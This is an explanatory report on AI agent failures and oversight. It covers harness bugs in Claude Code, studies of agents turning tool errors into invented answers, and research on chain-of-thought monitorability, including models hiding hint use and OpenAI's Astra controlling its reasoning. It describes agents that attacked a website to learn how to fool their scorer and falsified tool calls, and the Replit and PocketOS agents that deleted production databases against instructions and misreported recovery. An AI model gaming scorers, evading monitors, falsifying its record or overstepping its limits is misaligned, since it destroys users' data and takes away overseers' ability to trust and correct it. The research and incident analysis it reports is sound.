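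The reasoning bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only when a session sat idle for over an hour and then continued for several turns, which few automated tests do. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those engineers used to test the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

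A loss as small as 3% is hard to detect even with a suitable test. Suppose a change lowers an agent's pass rate from 80% to 77%. If engineers run each version 500 times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold, they would need nearly 3,000 runs of each version, or fewer if they compare results task by task. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs its evaluations used.

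In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) show that an agent's harness can change substantially without failing its tests. They ran 35 releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, twice each on the same 50 software repairs, using the same model throughout. One release used 52% more tokens per task than its predecessor, published a day earlier, but solved the same share of tasks (26%). Every change in that release had passed the project's automated tests.

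Success rates ranged from 23% to 39% across the releases, with no clear trend. The two runs of a task gave different results 12.3% of the time, so a release's score would typically vary by about 2.5 percentage points by chance. An experiment of this size can detect a jump in cost, but it would usually miss a loss of quality as small as the one Anthropic measured.

### What Anthropic changed, and how far to trust its account

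Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, measure the effect of individual lines, and gradually release any change that might lower the model's intelligence. It also promised that more of its staff would use the public version. Their use of that version might not have exposed the reasoning bug, since the display change hid the bug in most public sessions too.

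Anthropic also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising for automated review, but the engineers already knew the code was faulty, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

The account is detailed and unflattering enough to be credible, but it is still a company's description of its own product. It doesn't give the number of people affected or, apart from the 3%, the size of the harm. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users suspected the company of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied that it ever deliberately degrades its models. All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, so they are consistent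 with both the users' suspicion and Anthropic's explanation.

Outside measurements don't settle how bad the decline was. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so those tests show almost no decline. Kennedy's figure is so far from Anthropic's 3% that the two must measure different things, and Nolan doesn't describe the method Kennedy's team used.

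### Similar complaints in 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the previous summer. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

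A second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in a compiler, could make the software discard the most probable next token. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. A workaround had hidden it for months, until engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

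Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Recovery makes an agent more useful, but it also hides faults from tests that check only whether the agent finished the task. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting, although this time the faults were in the harness.

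When users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported a decline in its performance in autumn 2025, a group of engineers spent a week working only on that. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made Codex switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the decline also came from the way people used the product. They were having Codex summarise long conversations more often to free up space, and its accuracy fell with each summary.

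### An error page that became an industry report

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies an assistant that sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and uses models from eight providers. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests (small automated tests of separate pieces of code) and 827 checks that the system obeys certain rules. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that reached production while these tests and checks showed nothing wrong. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

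Wu calls a failure *fail-plausible* when the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. The clearest example comes from a nightly job in which a model extracts points of interest from about 290 notes and another model call looks for themes among them. One night, a malformed character in a note cut a request short, and the server rejected it with an error message. A simplified version of the code shows what happened next:

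```
summarise_note() {
    echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON"   # meant for the engineer
}
findings=$(summarise_note)            # saves whatever was printed
```

The script saved error messages as findings, so when the model looked for themes, it had those messages instead of points from the notes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened (Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models), and the assistant sent the analysis to its user as a routine report.

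The most important fix was to add `>&2` to the line that prints the message, so that the message goes to a separate channel for errors. Before this fix, the job kept running because a language model accepts any text as input.

In another case, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. In a third case, the model read a list of research papers related to the user's project, wrongly inferred that the project had shipped, and announced its release.

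### How often agents turn errors into answers

A controlled experiment gives some idea of how common this is, which Wu's study can't show. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Over 2,100 runs, the agents got the right answer 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs they reported a problem or gave no result, and in 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate of wrong or unsupported answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026.

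The kind of failure affected the results more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, which seems too strong, because the sum was right for the rows the agent received and an ordinary program would have produced the same number. The runs in which the system denied the agent permission to read a file are better evidence of invention. Agents mostly admitted failure, but 15.3% of those runs still ended in a false or unsupported answer.

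Wu's nightly job was probably more prone to making things up than these agents were. An agent that requests a file and gets an error can identify what the error refers to. In Wu's job, the model that looked for themes was given error messages presented as findings and told to make sense of them.

Kaynar and colleagues also used a stronger model to monitor the agents, supported by code that checked, for example, whether the values in an answer appeared in any tool's output. This cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%. With incomplete data, false answers fell proportionally much less, from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor began supervising each step only after a visible error, and an answer based on half a table would pass the code's check because its values do appear in a tool's output. To catch such an answer, the code would need the expected number of rows.

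In another condition, the agents acted without first writing out their reasoning. The share of right answers hardly changed, at 45.5%, but the share of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. An evaluation that counted only right answers would not have detected this increase.

### Who noticed, and what the checks achieved

According to Wu, a person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the silent failures, for instance because a digest looked shallow or a message didn't arrive. Unit tests caught almost none, largely because of the study's design, since a fault that the tests caught would never have become a silent failure. The 70% is a rough estimate rather than a count, and it comes from one unusually attentive user who had also built the system. The study also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet.

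Anthropic similarly credits users' reports and reproducible examples with making it possible to find the problems. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as a user would. A model also reviews the output every day. It has found real faults, including an invented claim, but it once flagged a complete text as cut short.

Wu also found that the rule checks would have fully prevented none of the first 15 incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. One function, for example, looked for a file in three places, all wrong for the production system. Its tests passed because they arranged the files according to the same mistaken assumption, much like the builders' own tests in τ^τ-Bench.

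After each incident, Wu added new checks, and judged that in 13 of the 15 cases (87%) they would block the same kind of failure in future, at least in large part. Both this figure and the 0% for the old checks are less informative than they look. A figure near zero was almost inevitable for the old checks, because any failure they had prevented would be absent from the study. The 87% is mainly Wu's judgement of what the new checks would do, not a count of repeat failures they blocked.

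Deliberately sabotaging a system gives stronger evidence of whether its checks work. Wu recreated ten known failures and six suspected ones, and the checks caught all 16 after further additions. The sabotage also exposed 67 checks that had passed for months without running any code, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong place. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how well they protect a system.

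The study wasn't independent of the system it measured, since Claude helped write the assistant's code, the incident reports and the paper, and no outsider classified the incidents. Wu acknowledges this and has published the incident reports and code, so others can check the numbers. The causal chains are convincing because each ends in a specific fault that an engineer could fix. The percentages describe one system over eight weeks and may not hold for other systems.

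### Which failures came from the model's freedom

Most of these failures began as ordinary software faults, and the model mainly affected how visible they were.

| Failure | Where it began | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Programming mistake | Kept working with less information |
| 25-word limit in Claude Code | Wording of the prompt | Wrote worse code |
| "Platform crisis" | Error message saved as data | Invented an explanation |
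| Announcement of a release | Papers added without explanation | Drew a false conclusion |
| Assistant silent for 13 hours | Agent's choice of file | Switched off its own replies |
| Backups failing for 60 days | Operating system's permissions | Nothing |

The job that reported the platform crisis was a workflow that ran its steps in a fixed order. Checking that each item reported as a finding actually was one would have helped, and so would letting the model answer that it had nothing to report. Restricting the model's choices would have made no difference, because it already had no choice of steps.

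The 13-hour silence came from an agent's freedom to choose where it wrote notes. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote notes in a file that it named HEARTBEAT.md. The system reserved that name for a control file, and any text in it led the model to answer with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component removed these acknowledgements before they reached the user, so every reply arrived empty. Every component worked as designed, but nobody had listed this sequence as a possibility. Wu fixed the problem by blocking the agent's file tools from writing to reserved files, which left the agent free to take notes anywhere else.

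The 25-word limit was different because it left the agent's tools and permissions unchanged. Engineers could read the new instruction in seconds but could not predict from it that Claude would write worse code. They could learn this only by running the agent many times with and without the instruction, on tasks hard enough to show the difference.

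## Whether an agent's written reasoning explains what it did

Most current agents run on reasoning models, whose written reasoning is called the *chain of thought*. Engineers often read it as a log of why an agent did something, which is partly justified. When a bug deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, the agent forgot why it had made its edits, so it had evidently been using the text. But the text can omit things that changed the model's answer, and experiments since 2025 have measured how often it does.

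### Why the text helps, and why it can mislead

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. When a problem takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Suppose the refund agent writes "delivered 9 May, today is 20 May, 11 days". Its decision then depends on that 11. If it wrongly refuses the refund, an engineer can see whether it miscounted the days or misread the policy, which she couldn't tell from the refusal alone.

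However, a model doesn't have to write down everything that influenced its decision. Training mostly rewards right answers, and the model can do a good deal of work without writing it down. Suppose a customer whose refund period has ended threatens to post a bad review. The agent writes that the shop should be generous about faulty goods, and issues the refund. The threat may have changed the decision, but an engineer who trusted the text would rewrite the policy on faulty goods. To find out whether the threat mattered, she would have to compare several runs with the threat to several without it.

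*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories, distinguishes models that need to write out their reasoning from models that only tend to. If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, it can hardly avoid leaving evidence of that reasoning. On easier tasks, the model writes out its reasoning only because it tends to, and further training could change that tendency.

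Models also present bad reasoning as if it were sound. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers that relied on blatantly illogical steps without admitting it. The researchers asked the same models to check this work in separate chats. With its extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its answers in which people had confirmed such a step. The researchers suggest that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, and a model that spots an error afterwards may not have noticed it while writing.

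### Anthropic's hint experiment

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used the same logic as the rerun with and without the threat. They gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The questions came from two standard tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (harder science). Some of the six kinds of hint were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others suggested wrongdoing, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

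The researchers looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They counted a disclosure only if the written reasoning acknowledged using the hint, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

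Both models disclosed hints less often on the harder test. Reasoning that omitted a hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so the omissions weren't a way to save space. Further training that rewarded right answers raised disclosure at first, but disclosure levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to give the rewarded answer in over 99% of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

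These rates show that the reasoning is not a complete log. But copying an answer from a hint takes a model almost no computation, so the experiment tested whether models usually write down what they do, not whether they need to. It doesn't show that a model could plan a long, complicated fraud without writing about it.

The rates also depend heavily on the models and the scoring. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in roughly 88% of cases, far more often than in Anthropic's experiment. Newer models may disclose more, or the study may have counted any mention of the hint, while Anthropic required the model to admit using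 it. Somebody who read only the answers would have seen no acknowledgement of the hint in about two thirds of cases.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) proposed *monitorability* as a more practical standard than complete disclosure. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second model, can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from what it can observe, such as whether the agent cheated. It differs from *faithfulness*, which is how fully the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow it. Similarly, the refund agent doesn't need to write that 11 is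 less than 30.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first, the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether it affected the answer. In the second, the agent solves a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and the monitor has to identify which one the agent used. In the third, the agent might misbehave, for example by cheating on a coding task with no honest solution, and the monitor has to determine whether it did.

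The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Tests with hints need a further correction, because a model sometimes picks the hinted answer anyway. If it picks that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it, the hint accounts for (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5, or 60%, of the hinted answers. A monitor shouldn't find the hint's influence in the rest. Chance can also create an apparent effect, as each version of a question gets only 30 runs. Guan and colleagues found that this had made monitorability appear to fall late in one training run, on a test of whether the model deliberately underperformed. By then the model had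 mostly stopped underperforming, so the monitor had little to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint had an effect and the remaining 40% to score the monitor.

In almost every setting OpenAI tried, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. OpenAI called most leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", but monitorability was very low on a test of whether models tell people what they want to hear.

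In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also reported good results for several leading models. They had a model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output. These ratings would catch missing steps and unreadable text. But the agent's remark about being generous with faulty goods would pass, because it is readable and would justify the refund even if the threat was the real cause. Emmons and colleagues say their method doesn't replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

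### Reasoning length, model size and training

OpenAI reports that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor, while Anthropic found that the longer pieces of reasoning were the ones that left out the hint. These findings may be compatible, because OpenAI mostly compared different settings for reasoning effort and Anthropic compared individual answers. A model may write a lot about a hard question without mentioning the hint that settled it. Models that are easier to monitor aren't necessarily more consistent, since errors varied more in longer runs in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues.

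Larger models can do more computation for each token, so they have less need to write out their reasoning. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. The largest model used more than a hundred times the initial training compute of the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and at least one was well off the trend, perhaps by chance.

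Researchers worry most about training pressure on the reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries not to apply strong direct pressure to the reasoning. Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. For example, a limit on length rewards a model for writing less. In December 2025, OpenAI had found no material loss of monitorability over two of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It warned that two runs were little evidence and that larger runs might give different results.

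After a model had answered, OpenAI's researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, with its earlier reasoning still in context. Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning behind its reply. The reply alone helped them less, because the models revealed less to the user than in their reasoning. Anyone debugging an agent, such as the refund engineer, could try a follow-up question on a saved trace, although OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

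### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chain of thought gave a monitor less information than Sol's. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed at greater lengths but remained in some tests.

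In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the patient. Its final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so they were sometimes a better guide than the reasoning to what had influenced Astra. In the coding tasks that had no honest solution, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't think this wording is necessarily deliberate, but an engineer who searches a trace for the word "bypass" can miss the workaround either way.

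Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning far better than earlier models. OpenAI tested this by adding odd instructions to ordinary questions, such as to reason only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. In reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a trivia question in its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. OpenAI had earlier found it reassuring that models had little control over their reasoning, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

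The trivia question probably needed only recall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes difficult reasoning should still leave evidence. But the set of tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning has grown a great deal. The card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can do this way may have increased about tenfold.

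OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control improved so much, but it is fairly confident that significant direct pressure on the reasoning didn't cause this. The control grew during reinforcement learning, which makes the two earlier training runs less reassuring. It also rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. If greater capability is the cause, the problem will probably get worse.

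### Accepting a weaker or costlier model

OpenAI's December results suggest that a developer can recover some readability by replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one at high effort. This uses more computing and gives up a little capability. OpenAI calls this a *monitorability tax* and says developers may have to accept it when the stakes are high. For a refund desk, the change may add a few cents and a few seconds per case, but that delay may be too long for an agent that has to keep up with a phone conversation.

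Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly, a method called recurrent depth. This saves computation, but safety researchers objected because some of the reasoning never appears as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the number of hidden steps in sequence was not substantially larger than in GPT-4, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Pachocki still accepts that the general trend is bad, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

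The argument against making sacrifices to keep a model's reasoning readable is that a better-behaved model may be safer than a more readable one. OpenAI released Astra largely on this argument. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is evidence that Astra behaves better, though a monitor might also raise fewer flags when a model's reasoning reveals less.

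Researchers also rely partly on readable reasoning to judge evidence of good behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples at the two highest effort settings, its reasoning included the suspicion that this might be a test. Apollo therefore didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere. If the same suspicion hadn't appeared in Astra's written reasoning, the low rates would have looked like stronger evidence than they were.

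OpenAI says it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well outside its training. It is looking at alternatives such as reading the model's internal activity directly. Until one of them works, the tradeoff for better monitoring seems worthwhile for agents whose mistakes are serious and hard to detect from their actions. It seems much less worthwhile for agents that fixed code already prevents from doing much harm.

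### When customers see only a summary

Many customers can't read the raw reasoning. Since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, OpenAI has shown users a summary written by a model instead. It gave several reasons, including protecting itself from competitors and keeping the raw text useful for monitoring by not training it to be presentable. The monitoring argument is reasonable, because a company that published all the raw reasoning would be under pressure to train away the embarrassing parts.

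Customers who see only a summary of an agent's reasoning have a harder time debugging the agent. If the refund agent's raw reasoning included "customer is threatening a bad review, easier to pay", a summary might shorten this to "considered the customer's circumstances". The engineer would then be reading one model's summary of another model's account of what it did. Outside evaluators also have limited access. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two days of a three-day test and could not read Sol's at all. A team that needs the raw text can run an open-weight model on its own servers, but it may have to accept a weaker model.

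### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were doing this. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents had done it. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

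Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and their written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. From their actions alone, they might seem to have been stealing the answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wrote about getting information on the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Agents also often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, added "However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued.

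METR qualifies these conclusions, noting that at least 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents put a lot of work into falsifying the record of their actions but seemed to make little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have disregarded who could read their reasoning because OpenAI doesn't train on it.

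The transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the participating agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore couldn't remove a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changed, as Anthropic did with its hints. METR's report relies on the motives the agents wrote down, which are good evidence that the agents were interested in the scorer but weaker evidence that nothing else mattered. An agent can leave a motive out of its reasoning more easily than it can invent the same motive hundreds of times. METR found little reasoning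 about hiding from people, for example, but the agents could have had that motive without writing it down.

The agents stated plainly in their transcripts what they were doing while OpenAI was still unaware of it. Readable reasoning helps only if a person or program reads it in time. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involves tools, including training and evaluations, and the system can alert staff who can stop a run. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue.

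Other changes don't depend on the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Anthropic has given Claude Code an automated check that deliberately ignores the agent's explanations.

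## The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database, although its user had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he got it back. The agent belonged to Replit, a service that builds apps from descriptions in everyday language, a practice known as "vibe coding". The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies.

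### What happened

Lemkin was building an app around a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. He had built his first prototype in a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. One project had cost him $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. He soon complained that the agent was using invented data and false test reports to hide bugs.

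On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live production database during a "code and action freeze". Under the standing instructions in a file called `replit.md`, the agent was to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had then run `npm run db:push` without asking. A command of that name usually alters a database's tables to match the definitions in an app's code, and it can remove tables missing from those definitions.

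Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the tool deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The records were real, but heise notes that the app was a demo.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would undo database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Neither account mentions any records that weren't recovered.

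Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data. He said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund.

### An instruction is not an access restriction

Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, so the agent could write to the live data throughout the project. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says Lemkin's team had never imagined that the database was shared in this way. The freeze didn't remove the agent's write access. It only added text to the agent's context, which made a change less likely by some unknown amount.

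Repeating the instruction didn't help much either. SaaStr reports that the agent got eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, though The Register quotes Lemkin linking those warnings to invented records. On 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit. Seconds after he posted this, the agent broke his new freeze.

An access restriction works differently. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, an administrator can create a separate account for the agent:

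```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON executives, companies TO agent;
```

This account can only read the two tables. If the agent tries to delete a row, the database rejects the command, regardless of the model's reasoning. An engineer can predict this from these two lines without knowing which model the agent uses. But the agent also couldn't add a column or correct a company's name, which is the sort of work Lemkin was paying for. A workable freeze would remove write access while it lasted and restore it afterwards.

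People need such restrictions too. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that his chief technology officer's first rule was never to touch the production database. Replit's setup for its agent would have been risky for a new employee.

### The agent's explanation

Many headlines repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A model writes such a statement afterwards, in answer to an upset user, so it is even weaker evidence of why the model acted than reasoning written before the action. Several other parts of the explanation can be checked. Masad confirmed the deletion, but the claim about recovery was false. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", though Lemkin had been working with it for nine days.

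The order of events is also odd, because by the agent's account the database already looked empty when it ran the command. Perhaps an earlier action had emptied it, or perhaps the agent's query was faulty and the data was still there. Telling which would require the logs of the run. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit evidently didn't consider the agent's explanation sufficient.

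SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. The evidence for this is weak, since the agent answered "Yes" when Lemkin asked about it and wrote that it had acted without permission. Lemkin's complaints about invented data began before he reported the deletion and were about bugs in the app. The agent also made a false claim about recovery, but Masad said it had no access to the right internal documentation. A model without that information could easily produce a confident wrong answer without aiming to deceive.

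The agent's wrong answer could have done more harm than the deletion. SaaStr writes that the answer nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time. The backup system's controls would have been a better source than the agent on whether the data could be recovered.

### What Replit changed, and what it costs

Replit began separating development and production databases within days of the deletion. The agent now works on the development database and, according to Replit's *Development and production*, cannot modify the production one, so a bad `db:push` would damage only test data. For most apps, the agent can still read the live data through a copy.

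The old arrangement was simpler because a change to the tables took effect at once. Now the user has to apply it to the production database when publishing the app. Replit uses a conventional program with fixed rules for this step, as Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. The program flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, and the app may go offline briefly. Users have to correct live records by hand, and they pay for the production database's storage and computing.

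Users can also make mistakes when approving changes. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit deletes the column's data. Non-programmers, the customers Replit most wants, may not recognise the danger.

The second change was a planning-only mode, which Replit launched in September 2025. Replit's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that discusses the project and lists tasks but doesn't change code or data until the user clicks "Start building". The mode adds a round of approval, and Replit charges for the planning. The agent also can't test an idea by trying it while planning. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since the agent can change code and data again as soon as building starts.

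Replit has since given up much of that protection. Its current guidance, *Plan vs build mode*, says that planning no longer needs a separate mode and that users who want a plan without implementation should say so explicitly. The safeguard is again an instruction, like the ones Lemkin's agent ignored. This is more convenient, and a lapse matters less now that the agent can't write to the production database, but a user who needs a real code freeze is not much better off than Lemkin was.

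The third change made it easier to restore data. A rollback returns the code, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint together. For production data, Replit's *Data recovery* describes a continuous history that lets users return to any second in the past seven days, or 28 days on the more expensive plans, though a longer history costs more to store.

Restoring also discards any changes made after the chosen moment. If a faulty update reaches a shop's database at 10:00 and somebody notices at 16:00, going back to 9:59 erases six hours of orders along with the fault. A seven-day window doesn't help with damage that nobody notices for eight days, and some of the failures in Wu's assistant went unnoticed for much longer.

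### The PocketOS deletion in 2026

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

PocketOS hosted its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and sent Railway a request to delete a storage volume. The token was valid, so Railway carried out the request as it would have for a person or a script. The volume also held the backups, so the request deleted them too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the whole episode took nine seconds.

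| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned work | Building an app, under a freeze | A task in the test environment |
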